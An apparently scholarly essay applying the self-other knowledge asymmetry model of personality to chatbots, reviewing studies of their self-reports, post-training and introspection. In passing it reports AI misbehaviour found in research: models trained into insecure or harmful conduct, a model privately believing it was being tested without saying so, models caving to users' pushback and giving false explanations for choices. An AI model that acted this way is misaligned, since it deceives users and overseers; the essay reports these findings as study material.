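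Much of this fits the SOKA model. Extraversion is easy to observe and close to neutral in desirability, so neither self-ratings nor observers' ratings should be much more accurate. Conscientiousness is also easy to observe, but most people would like to have it, so observers should judge it more accurately than people judge it in themselves.

Whether openness fits the model depends on how we classify it. Connelly and Ones describe it as hard to see because it consists largely of thoughts. If so, the model's two predictions conflict, and we learn much less from the result. *Unique Predictive Power of Other-Rated Personality* (Luan, Poorthuis and colleagues, 2019) instead gives openness as an example of a trait that is both highly visible and evaluative, in which case the model predicts the observers' large lead.

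According to the model, people should judge their own emotional stability better than observers do, but here observers' ratings predict job performance better than self-ratings. Job performance is a poor criterion for how anxious someone is, though, because managers are more likely to notice whether an employee seems calm than whether the employee feels calm, and colleagues can also see how calm the employee seems. In the diary studies, where the criterion is daily emotion, self-ratings predict better. Both results could be right if self-ratings and observers' ratings capture different parts of the same trait.

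Colleagues may also predict job performance well because they know how a person behaves at work, whereas people rate themselves on their lives in general. *A narrower scope or a clearer lens for personality* tested this with 291 people who rated 97 others. Ratings from personal acquaintances who knew the person only outside work still predicted job performance better than the person's own ratings did, so familiarity with the workplace can't be the whole explanation.

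The choice of observer still matters a great deal. Observers' ratings of extraversion had an average correlation of .35 with grades, while self-ratings had almost none. The strongest correlations came from headteachers, referees and interviewers. Friends' and classmates' ratings predicted grades much less well, and some of their correlations were negative. Connelly and Ones suspect that a pupil who is lively and talkative with the headteacher is showing ambition as much as sociability. If so, these observers predicted grades well partly because their ratings of extraversion were picking up ambition.

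The observers' figures for job performance come from only six or seven samples with fewer than 1,200 people, and the self-ratings come from other studies with many more people. A fairer test would compare both kinds of rating for the same people. Connelly and Ones could do this for one outcome, the first impression people make on strangers, which self-ratings and observers' ratings predicted about equally well on all five traits.

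### Later tests

The handbook chapter *Self–Other Knowledge Asymmetry (SOKA) Model* (2020) sorts the replications and extensions of the model into three areas: everyday behaviour, moral and prosocial behaviour, and emotional experience.

The second prediction should be most accurate for moral behaviour, since hardly anything is more evaluative than whether someone is a good person. But moral behaviour is also the hardest to find a criterion for. Vazire and Mehl point out that their recorders could detect talking and laughing but not helping others or showing respect, because a coder has to interpret what a person is doing before calling it help. Researchers could ask the person's friends to judge, but that criterion would be biased towards other friends' ratings, just as a diary is biased towards self-ratings.

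Ability tests avoid this problem because their answers are right or wrong. Abilities also gave Vazire (2010) the clearest support for the second prediction, as friends judged people's intelligence and creativity more accurately than people judged their own. Hofer, Langmann and colleagues (2022) later studied six abilities in 175 young adults: verbal, numerical and spatial intelligence, creativity, and emotional competence with oneself and with others. The participants, people who knew them well, and strangers who had met them on a three-minute speed date all estimated the participants' abilities.

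The results were quite different from Vazire's. People were the most accurate judges of most of their own abilities. Only those who knew them well could estimate their verbal intelligence, and, oddly, only the strangers could estimate their spatial intelligence. Hofer and colleagues also found that the differences in accuracy weren't related to how observable each ability was or how much people's self-worth depended on it.

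This is a more serious problem for the model than the arguing result, because it concerns the kind of trait on which the model had seemed strongest. It also bears on Vazire's explanation that we judge ourselves badly when we have a lot at stake. But with only six abilities, the study could easily have missed a moderate pattern across them. Self-worth is also not quite the same as evaluativeness, because most people agree that it is good to be clever, including those whose self-respect doesn't depend on it.

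The best judge of a trait may also change with the circumstances. *A Consensus Statement on self-knowledge conceptualization, measurement, outcomes and changeability* (Thielmann, Back and colleagues, 2026), which Vazire co-authored, reviewed the research on self-knowledge. According to the Max Planck Institute's *How Well Do People Know Themselves* (2026), it concluded that self-knowledge depends on context and can change, and is not a general skill. A person might then judge the same trait well at one time and badly at another, which a rule based only on the trait's observability and evaluativeness can't predict.

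## What does a chatbot draw on when it describes itself?

The SOKA model's first prediction depends on people having evidence about themselves that their friends lack. For example, people can feel their own anxiety. A chatbot could have a similar advantage over its readers only if it had private evidence about itself. It may have none, and its answers to a questionnaire may only repeat what it learned from text.

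This assumption is hard to test because a chatbot could draw on several things at once. Its training text describes AI systems and personality tests, and post-training may reward certain self-descriptions. The chatbot also has its instructions and whatever it has already written in the conversation. It might have some access to its own internal states too, which would be the only private source.

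### Training text

A new chatbot's training text is written before the chatbot exists, so any AI systems it describes are earlier ones. It may include thousands of complaints about how cautious ChatGPT used to be, but no reviews of the new chatbot. If the new chatbot resembles the earlier ones, self-descriptions based on this text could still be roughly right.

Text about AI also affects how models behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on varying amounts of writing about AI. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse, and extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misbehaviour score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. The experiment didn't measure self-descriptions, but if the same text shapes those too, a model could describe itself correctly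 without any private evidence, because it would behave as the text describes.

Models also learn about personality tests in training. For example, *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-4o could identify an item as a measure of extraversion from a short Big Five questionnaire. A model that has learned how a questionnaire works can produce a plausible profile for anyone, including itself. Contreras wrote new items, which a model can't recognise, but it can still infer what they are meant to measure.

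In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) show how coherent these profiles can be. They had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposite traits, such as "uninspiring" and "charismatic", and checked whether the self-ratings combined traits in the same way as people's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. The match was close for the models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, with correlations between .76 and .87, but poor for most of the open models, which anyone can download. Llama 4, for example, rated itself as kind and respectful, but also as traitorous and ferocious.

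Some of Llama 4's contradictions may be noise, since Prama and colleagues asked for each rating only once. But the coherent profiles aren't necessarily more accurate. Someone who knows that loyal characters tend to be kind can fill in a consistent questionnaire about a stranger, and a model could do the same from its knowledge of stories. GPT-5.0's closest matches included two human doctors as well as three artificial beings, among them the android Data from *Star Trek*, so the model's self-image may not come from science fiction. Perhaps they all matched simply because they are clever, kind and helpful.

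### Post-training

There is more direct evidence that post-training shapes self-reports. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) gave a 48-item questionnaire to 67 open models before and after post-training. Half the items described warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning. Post-training raised scores on these items by an average of .20 on a 0-to-1 scale. Scores rose in 62 of the 67 models, and the average rose for the models from each of the 11 organisations.

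Part of the increase could come from a change of format. A model that hasn't had post-training can't follow a chat-style question, so Plisiecki and colleagues gave it plain text and allowed it to output only the numbers on the response scale.

The other half of the items described distress, loss of control and personal flaws. Plisiecki and colleagues had 41 chatbots answer them twice, once as themselves and once as a typical person. The quarter that claimed the least distress scored .19 as themselves but .47 as a typical person. They could evidently give answers that described distress, but didn't give them about themselves. The quarter that claimed the most distress scored about the same both times (.54 and .58).

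Post-training doesn't always suppress claims of distress. Averaged over the 67 models, scores on these items barely moved, because they rose in some developers' models and fell in others'. Some changes were very large, such as a drop from .47 to .08 in one model from Alibaba's Qwen series. After post-training, larger models claimed less distress than smaller ones, though size had made almost no difference before. Plisiecki and colleagues compare this to social desirability bias in people, except that whoever prepared the training data, rather than the model, is managing the impression.

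These items overlap with neuroticism, where people's advantage over observers comes from feeling their own distress. If a developer trains a chatbot not to claim distress, the chatbot's low self-rating on neuroticism mostly reflects the developer's decision. The rating could still be correct, but it wouldn't be evidence that the chatbot drew on private information about itself.

Self-ratings only partly match what developers say about their products, though. Prama and colleagues had two people list the traits developers mention in their published documents. The most common were being knowledgeable, competent and obedient. Nearly all the models rated themselves as knowledgeable and competent, but they differed widely on obedience. DeepSeek V3's self-rating leaned towards the rebellious end of the scale, although obedience is one of the traits DeepSeek's documents mention most often.

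Contreras suggests that post-training teaches models to describe themselves as helpful assistants without making them behave accordingly. This is plausible because a developer can use a few example conversations to train a model to call itself careful, but making it careful in every kind of task is much harder. However, a developer that wants a careful chatbot will probably try to do both, so the chatbot's self-description may be true.

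### Habits that no one has described

Training can also change how a model describes itself even when the training examples contain no self-descriptions. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code. When asked about themselves, the models gave answers such as "The code I write is insecure".

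Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) found something similar for a much broader tendency, harmfulness, in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. Training a model on wrong answers to trivia questions can make it generally toxic. They used such data to make versions of GPT-4.1 harmful, then reversed the change with other data. The harmful versions rated themselves significantly more harmful than the original model and the repaired versions rated themselves.

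This is encouraging for anyone who wants to give chatbots personality questionnaires. Harmfulness is a general tendency, much like a personality trait, and the self-ratings changed along with the behaviour. But each model was compared only with versions of itself trained to behave very differently. A personality questionnaire has to detect ordinary differences between models from different developers, which is harder.

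A model that describes one habit correctly may still be wrong about others. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* that a very small addition to a model is enough to make it describe a trained habit, but that this self-awareness is specific to the domain and doesn't always appear.

Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest an explanation for the insecure-code result that doesn't require the model to examine itself. The model's original training text may have linked insecure code to statements by people admitting that they write it. Further training on such code would then make the model more likely to produce those statements. Its self-description would still be true, which is enough for a questionnaire. But an outsider who had seen the same training examples could have reached the same conclusion.

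### The conversation itself

Companies usually put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before a conversation. If the prompt contains the chatbot's name, the chatbot can give its name correctly without any self-knowledge. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI", which is true when GPT-4o says it but probably comes from the prompt or the training data.

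Instructions can also change the self-report considerably. Plisiecki and colleagues normally asked chatbots to answer as themselves. When they instead asked about the chatbot's own functional equivalent of each state, the chatbots ranked differently, and scores under the two instructions correlated at only .60 for the distress items and .43 for the warmth items. A chatbot's self-description therefore depends partly on how it interprets the question.

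A chatbot can also draw conclusions about itself from what it has just written. Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, tested this with temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. They had a model write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. Under their "lightweight" definition, a correct answer counts as introspection if the temperature helped cause it, even if only through its effect on the sentence.

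In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) think this definition is too broad. Suppose a nurse takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. He can correctly say that he has a fever, and the fever caused his answer, but he learned about it only from a thermometer that anyone could read.

They repeated the experiment with four models from OpenAI and Google, but varied the request. The models nearly always judged their temperature to be high when asked for a "crazy" sentence and low when asked for a "factual" one. The actual setting made little difference. The models were also no better at judging their own temperature than other models shown the same request and sentence, and none did better than chance.

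In many questionnaire studies, a chatbot can't base its self-description on anything it said earlier. Contreras, Plisiecki and colleagues, and Prama and colleagues all put each item in a separate conversation.

### What would show privileged access?

Privileged access is a way of learning about oneself that an outsider with the same public evidence doesn't have. Binder and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly reports being bad at multiplying three-digit numbers. If its training data included many corrections of its multiplication, another model could infer the weakness from those corrections. The report would be evidence of privileged access only if the weakness couldn't be inferred from the training data.

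Researchers therefore usually test for privileged access by training two models on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model then predicts its own behaviour in new situations better than the second model predicts it, the first model must be drawing on something besides those examples.

Binder and colleagues ran this test with several models, using about 30,000 examples. They asked, for example, what the second letter of a model's answer to a prompt would be, or whether the model would choose the option that brings in more money. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The table shows how often the predictions were right.

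| Model whose behaviour was predicted | Its own predictions | Other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Llama 3.1 70B, giving in to the user | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

The first two rows are good evidence of privileged access. Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so the gap can't be due to one model being better at the task in general. More training didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

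Binder and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed its behaviour, but they didn't train it on any new predictions. On questions where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

They suspect that the models simulate themselves. To predict the second letter of its answer, a model may start to work out the answer and read off the letter. Another model can't do this because it would arrive at a different answer. Self-simulation would be an advantage, but probably a narrow one. The models failed on questions about longer replies, such as how long a reply would be or whether a film review they wrote would be positive, perhaps because they can't work out so much text before answering. Most of the behaviour that makes a chatbot seem warm or long-winded appears in these longer replies.

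The last row of the table, which is closer to personality, covers whether Llama would abandon its answer when a user asked, "Are you sure?" Both models predicted this fairly well, but Llama had no advantage over GPT-4o. Giving in to users is a general habit that shows in behaviour, and GPT-4o, an outsider, learned it from enough examples.

#### Is a model just similar to itself?

Song, Mahowald and Hu object to comparisons like these because models with similar training make similar predictions, and each model is most similar to itself. A model might therefore predict itself best without any special access, much as a woman may guess her identical twin's favourite film by naming her own.

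To deal with this, they tested 21 open models, including some that were nearly identical, such as models that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. They measured which of two sentences each model found more probable, and separately asked it which sentence was better English. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match a near-twin's.

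Song, Mahowald and Hu found that the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded .25, and that the probabilities of a nearly identical model fitted the answers about as well. A second experiment, on choosing the next word of a text, gave the same result. This is strong evidence against privileged access to word probabilities, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of privileged access. Unlike Binder and colleagues, Song and colleagues gave the models no practice in describing themselves.

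#### Newer experiments

Experiments from 2026 have also produced conflicting results. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested newer models that had no special training. The tasks included predicting a particular word of their own reply and which side they would take in an ethical dilemma after thinking it through. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and the difference was statistically significant (p = .021). But the other models had no training on the behaviour they had to predict, so the two sets of predictions weren't based on the same evidence.

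*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanation of its answer helps predict what it will do in other cases. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from models in other developers' families that had given the same answer, even when those models were more capable. The result is interesting because the explanations cover more than a single letter or word. But a model from another family is less similar to the one it is explaining, so the twin objection applies here too.

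*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes training two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would affect a model's answer. Training made them much better at this, but each model was no better at judging claims about itself than the other model was after training on the same claims, so an outsider could learn as much about a model from those claims as the model itself could.

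The results vary with the task as well as the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), another review, adds a different kind of evidence for privileged access. Some researchers train a language model to describe another model's internal activity in words, and this usually works better if they start from a copy of the model they are studying. A model may therefore contain information that helps to interpret its own activity, but it doesn't necessarily use that information when it answers a questionnaire.

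### Noticing a planted concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested models' access to their internal states more directly. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that a word such as "bread" produces inside Anthropic's Claude models. After telling the model in a separate conversation that researchers might have injected a thought, Lindsey added the pattern to its internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything.

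At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Lindsey counted only cases where the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, so it can't have inferred the concept from its own output. Adding the patterns also didn't make the model more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

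This is evidence that internal activity can sometimes affect a self-report directly, but Lindsey stresses that failure is still the norm. The model rarely detected an injection unless it was told about injections. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injected concept.

Researchers have since reproduced the basic result in open models, but they disagree about what it means. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models could often detect that something had happened but not identify what. Their guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". Accuracy also depends heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a document about introspection improved one model's accuracy but lowered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from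 75.2% to 37.9%.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspect that the models can detect that something is odd but not what it is. They added trials in which they left the model's internal activity alone and instead told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. The two models that had detected injections well often reported an injection in these trials too. Even when they could choose between "injection", "manipulated prompt" and "nothing", they couldn't tell the two kinds of interference apart.

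Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models had learned to predict measurements of their own internal activity. A simple program given only the words of the input did equally well, so the models could have succeeded by classifying the sentences they read, without access to their own activity. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that none of this proves models can't introspect. The Claude models that did best in Lindsey's experiments were also the most capable overall, so the far stronger models of late 2026 might do better.

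A chatbot could detect planted concepts perfectly and still not know its own personality. Detecting a concept concerns a single moment, whereas rating oneself on a trait requires comparing one's behaviour across many situations with other people's. A woman can be certain that she is thinking about bread without knowing whether she talks more than most people. Similarly, a chatbot's internal state when it reads the item "Is outgoing, sociable" may have little to do with how it behaves in a long conversation.

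Lindsey also distinguishes between a self-description being accurate and its depending on the thing it describes. A model may correctly call itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, because it learned to in training. It would probably still do so if someone secretly changed its design. "I am careful" could likewise be accurate without depending on how the model behaves. The models that became harmful and then rated themselves as harmful gave more evidence of this dependence, because their self-ratings changed when their behaviour did.

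### Do people do any better?

People also infer a lot about themselves from evidence that others can see. According to the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, from the 1960s and 1970s, we learn about our own attitudes and feelings partly by observing what we do and in what circumstances. A man who isn't sure whether he likes his job may notice that he keeps looking for reasons to stay at home and conclude that he dislikes it, as could a colleague who noticed the same thing. Bem thought we rely on this kind of evidence most when our inner cues are weak or ambiguous.

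The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often don't know why they do things either, and explain their behaviour with whatever reason seems plausible. In their best-known example, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right. When asked why, they hardly ever mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that position could have affected their choice.

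Language models have done something very similar. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which the example questions in a prompt always listed the correct answer first. The models then favoured the first answer on new questions too, but generally gave other reasons when asked to explain their choices.

So the difference between people and chatbots is one of degree. But Nisbett and Wilson were writing mainly about the causes of behaviour, and people can be wrong about why they are nervous but right that they are. People also have feelings that last for hours and memories of how they behaved before. In Vazire's study, people predicted their own nervous behaviour better than their friends did, so some of these feelings and memories must be useful evidence.

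A chatbot usually can't recall its past conversations, so it lacks the evidence that Bem thought people fall back on. Some products now save notes about earlier chats, but these cover only one user's conversations, and researchers normally give questionnaires without them. A person who can't tell by introspection whether she is cautious can think back over the past year, but a chatbot has only what training has left in it and what the prompt contains. In Contreras's study, the human raters had read some of each model's replies, while the model rated itself without seeing any of them.

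## What would the model predict for a chatbot?

Vazire defined observability and evaluativeness for people, who have feelings that nobody else can see and a self-image to protect. A chatbot may have neither, so we have to find the nearest equivalent of each property before we can apply the SOKA model.

### How much text does an observer need?

Most people who judge a chatbot see only what it writes, so for them a trait is observable if it shows in a transcript. Some habits, such as frequent use of bulleted lists, show in almost every transcript, but others show only when someone compares many. For example, a chatbot might recommend slightly lower salaries to women than to men who ask for advice about a job offer. No single reply would look odd, so a user could chat with it for a year without noticing. A researcher who sent the same question a thousand times under different names would soon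 find the pattern.

Some invented numbers show how much the amount of text matters. Suppose that lasting differences between chatbots explain half of the variation in how many lists a single conversation contains, but only 5% of the variation in some subtler habit. By a standard formula, differences that explain a share r of the variation in single conversations explain nr / (1 + (n − 1)r) of the variation in averages over n conversations. The maximum accuracy is the square root of that share. Someone who reads one conversation per chatbot can judge the use of lists with an accuracy of at most .71 and the subtler habit with at most .22. The limit for the subtler habit rises to .72 with twenty conversations per chatbot and to .99 with a thousand.

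A researcher may therefore easily see a trait that a user can't. Spouses likewise notice things about each other that strangers miss, but a researcher can ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times, which isn't practical with a person.

Adding observers may also stop helping beyond some point. In *Beyond Self-Reports*, Huang and Hadfi (2025) had GPT-4o play 100 characters with different personalities. Fifteen simulated friends, relatives and colleagues each held five conversations with a character and then rated it. The average ratings improved little beyond five to seven observers. Each extra observer brought new conversations as well as a new opinion, so we can't tell which of the two produced the earlier improvement.

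### Reading a chatbot from the inside

Friends find inner traits hard to judge because they can't feel what the other person feels. A chatbot's inner workings aren't private in this way, because its developer can record every number the model computes. Researchers have begun to translate these numbers into words.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. If the description leaves out too much, the rebuilding fails, so training favours informative descriptions. When they used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model believed it was in a test but didn't say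 so. The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers confirmed such findings with other methods.

Someone who read only the transcripts would have missed those cases, and transcripts may soon leave out even more. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that models increasingly think without writing their thoughts down, and that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

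An outsider with access to a chatbot's internal activity may therefore know an inner trait better than the chatbot does. The SOKA model doesn't cover such an observer, because no friend or spouse has that access. For chatbots, its prediction about inner traits makes sense only for observers who read transcripts.

Vazire and Mehl thought there was no way to measure a person's inner experience without asking the person. For chatbots, the same access could provide one. Researchers could use a chatbot's internal activity as the criterion and compare both its self-report and transcript readers' ratings with it. This would work only as well as the translation of that activity does, and nobody has yet validated such a translation as a measure of personality.

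### What does post-training reward?

Vazire thinks people misjudge their desirable traits because they have so much at stake. Post-training can slant a chatbot's self-descriptions even if the chatbot has nothing at stake. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent of evaluativeness is therefore how strongly post-training rewards a description such as "I am patient". Developers do have an ideal in mind. *Alignment*, Anthropic's web page about one of its research teams, describes efforts to "develop and implement the ideal persona" for Claude.

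Developers don't always reward what people admire in each other. Most people would like to be brave, but a developer has little reason to train a chatbot to call itself brave. Having feelings is neither good nor bad in a person, but a developer may care a lot about whether its chatbot claims to have them.

As with people, self-ratings would rank chatbots in the wrong order only if the errors in those ratings differed between chatbots. This could happen if one developer trained its chatbot to be modest about its abilities and another trained its chatbot to sound confident, regardless of what either chatbot could do.

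Post-training could also make self-reports more accurate. A developer that wants a patient chatbot can train it to be patient, whereas a person doesn't become brilliant by wanting to be. If some developers work harder on patience than others, and their chatbots both behave more patiently and describe themselves as more patient, the self-reports will reflect a real difference in behavior. The prediction that observers judge desirable traits better carries over to chatbots only if developers shape what chatbots say about themselves more than, or differently from, how they behave.

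### Four accounts

These translations leave room for at least four views of how chatbots' self-reports work.

On the full-transfer account, observability and evaluativeness both matter in chatbots as they do in people. A chatbot should judge its neutral, hard-to-observe traits better than observers can, and observers should judge its desirable traits better than it can. The best reason to believe this is that models have sometimes predicted details of their own answers better than other models could. The account also becomes more plausible as models do more of their thinking out of sight, because people reading transcripts can't see that thinking, just as friends can't feel a person's anxiety.

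But a chatbot would also have to know whether its inner states are unusual, and it isn't obvious whom it should compare itself with. If some chatbots compare themselves with people and others with older chatbots, their self-ratings could rank them in the wrong order even if each knew its own behaviour perfectly.

The desirability-only account drops the chatbot's private advantage and keeps the distortion of desirable traits. It is simpler, since post-training acts directly on what a chatbot says about itself, whether or not the chatbot can examine its own states. People may also lack this advantage for some states. In the comments on Vazire's National Humanities Center essay, the philosopher Dan Haybron suggests that we often can't feel a diffuse mood such as mild depression, and infer it from how much we sleep or how often we lose our temper. Other people can see these signs too, so Haybron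 asks his wife when he really wants to know how he is doing. A chatbot might have to infer all of its inner traits this way, from signs that observers can also see.

Contreras proposes a version of this account to explain why self-reports of guardedness didn't match readers' ratings. Post-training may attach more value to caution than to long-windedness, so that models describe themselves as careful however they behave. This would explain an exaggeration that all the models share better than it explains differences between them. The self-ratings differed between models, with Claude Opus 4.6's unusually low, so the account must also explain why some models claimed more caution than others.

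On the text-source account, a chatbot's self-report is as accurate as the text it draws on, whatever the trait. In the clearest case, Huang and Hadfi gave each character a list of adjectives, such as "timid, silent, unsociable", and repeated the list in the prompt for the questionnaire. The self-reports followed the list almost perfectly for all five traits, whether or not a trait was easy to observe or desirable. A chatbot without such a list has to rely on its training text, which may describe it inaccurately.

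This account can become too flexible to test. People write more about the chatbot habits they can see, so the training text may be more accurate about visible traits. It may also be too flattering about desirable ones. A supporter could use either possibility to explain a result that didn't fit the account. To test it, researchers need to establish how the training text describes a chatbot before they compare the chatbot's self-report with its behaviour.

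According to the no-trait account, chatbots have no stable traits for anyone to know. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for this account, arguing that chatbots don't fully meet any of six defining criteria for personality.

The table shows what each account predicts when observers read transcripts. For a chatbot, an inner neutral trait might be how often it considers a second answer before writing its first. A visible neutral trait might be how often it uses lists, and a visible desirable trait might be how patiently it explains things.

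| Account | Inner, neutral | Visible, neutral | Visible, desirable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transfer | Chatbot more accurate; fairly low agreement | Both accurate; highest agreement | Observers more accurate; low agreement |
| Desirability only | Chatbot has no advantage; low agreement | Observers often more accurate; highest agreement | Observers clearly more accurate; low agreement |
| Text source | Chatbot as accurate as its text; lowest agreement | Chatbot as accurate as its text; highest agreement | Chatbot as accurate as its text; agreement depends on observers |
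| No trait | Neither accurate; no agreement | Neither accurate; no agreement | Neither accurate; no agreement |

### An example with invented numbers

Multiplying self accuracy by observer accuracy gives the predicted agreement as a number. All the accuracies below are invented. Those for people follow the SOKA model. The chatbots judge every trait with an accuracy of .2, as the text-source account would predict if their training text were an equally poor source on every trait.

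| Trait | People: self × observers | Agreement | Chatbots: self × observers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner, neutral | .6 × .3 | .18 | .2 × .3 | .06 |
| Visible, neutral | .6 × .6 | .36 | .2 × .6 | .12 |
| Visible, desirable | .25 × .5 | .125 | .2 × .5 | .10 |

In people, agreement is lowest on the desirable trait, where self-ratings are poor, but in the chatbots it is lowest on the inner trait, where they lack the advantage people have. The chatbots' self-ratings are equally accurate on all three traits, so the order depends only on the observers' accuracy. A prompt that described the chatbots better would raise agreement on all three traits without changing the order. If it raised their self-accuracy to .9, agreement would be .27, .54 and .45.

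The desirability-only account can produce the human order without any private advantage. Suppose the chatbots judge both neutral traits with an accuracy of .3 and the desirable trait with only .1. Agreement is then .09 on the inner trait, .18 on the other neutral trait and .05 on the desirable trait. The desirable trait again comes last, although the chatbots never judge a trait better than the observers do. If their accuracy on the desirable trait fell only to .2, agreement on it would be .10 and the inner trait would come last instead. Even a clear ranking of the traits by agreement therefore can't separate these accounts, so a study also needs a criterion.

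Even the ranking would be hard to establish. With 25 chatbots, as in Contreras's study, chance typically moves a correlation near zero by about .2 in either direction. Distinguishing an agreement correlation of .06 from one of .12 would require more than two thousand unrelated chatbots, far more than anyone could collect. Researchers can create as many characters as they want with persona prompts, but each prompt gives its character a description to copy, which makes the text-source account more likely to be right about those characters.

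The example also assumes that the chatbots and their observers make unrelated errors, which is doubtful when the observer is an LLM judge. Contreras derives a check for this that also requires human ratings. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chatbots judge a trait with an accuracy of .2, human readers with .6 and an LLM judge with .5. If the three sets of ratings have only the trait in common, the self-reports correlate at .12 with the human ratings and .10 with the judge's, and the human ratings correlate at .30 with the judge's. In that case, the self-human correlation can't be lower than the product of the other two, which is .03, because that product equals the self-human correlation multiplied by the square of the judge's accuracy, and accuracy can't exceed 1.

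If the chatbots' errors correlate at .5 with the judge's because both learned the same ideas about what assistants are like, the correlation between self-reports and the judge's ratings rises to about .52, and the product becomes .16. The self-human correlation is still .12, which is now too low for the trait alone to explain all three correlations. With a few dozen models, though, only a large violation would be distinguishable from chance.

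### Do chatbots have traits to know?

If the no-trait account is right, there is no point asking whether a chatbot or its observers know its traits better. Zierahn and colleagues reviewed studies that gave language models Big Five questionnaires. They compared the results with six features that psychologists commonly attribute to personality traits.

| Feature of a trait | Evidence that chatbots have it | Evidence that they don't |
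|---|---|---|
| Comes from something internal | Answers to related questions often fit together | Answers vary with the format of the test |
| Stable over time | Repeated tests gave similar scores in some studies | Bodroža and colleagues found limited stability |
| Consistent across situations | Very little | Scores change with wording, persona prompts and conversation partners |
| Differs between individuals | Some studies found different profiles | Most models call themselves open, conscientious, agreeable and calm |
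| Affects behaviour | Persona prompts change models' essays, social media posts and risk-taking | Self-ratings don't consistently predict honesty, social bias or flattery of users |
| Describes behaviour usefully | None cited | Items such as "I leave my belongings around" don't apply, and models often refuse to answer |

The conclusion that chatbots fully meet none of the six seems stronger than the evidence supports. Zierahn and colleagues themselves call the evidence on stability over time insufficient and inconclusive, and the evidence on behaviour mixed. A lack of good studies doesn't show that chatbots lack stable traits. "Fully" is also a demanding standard, since people's behaviour varies with the situation too.

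A larger problem is that most of the evidence comes from questionnaires that the models filled in about themselves. Unstable self-reports are as compatible with chatbots having traits and describing them badly as with their having no traits. The flattering profile that most models share fits the desirability-only account particularly well, but models that all rate themselves as agreeable may still differ in how agreeable they are.

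Zierahn and colleagues report an argument that a model's answers may reflect only a probability distribution over words. This can't settle the matter, because everything a language model writes comes from such a distribution, including the replies that make one model seem more cautious than another. The important question is whether those differences last.

Behaviour is therefore better evidence than questionnaires, and it counts against a strong version of the no-trait account. In Contreras's study, human readers and LLM judges partly agreed about which models were more cautious, which would be very unlikely if the models didn't differ. But every model answered the same 20 prompts, without persona prompts, so the study doesn't show that the differences would persist in very different situations.

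Sensitivity to persona prompts is the hardest finding to reconcile with the idea that chatbots have traits. A shy person can act boldly for an evening, but one sentence in a prompt can make a chatbot shy, bold or rude for an entire conversation. One possible answer is to treat each combination of a model and a prompt as a separate individual, as Huang and Hadfi did with their 100 characters, so that changes caused by the prompt count as differences between individuals. This preserves the idea of a trait but creates a problem for the SOKA model, because much of the trait is then in the prompt, which anyone with access can read.

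Zierahn and colleagues' most convincing argument is about the usefulness of human trait words, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of traits. They accept that language models may have stable traits of their own, such as, they suggest, how strictly a model follows instructions and its writing style. Their review therefore supports only a weak no-trait account, in which the Big Five don't describe chatbots well. The SOKA model could still apply to traits that describe them better.

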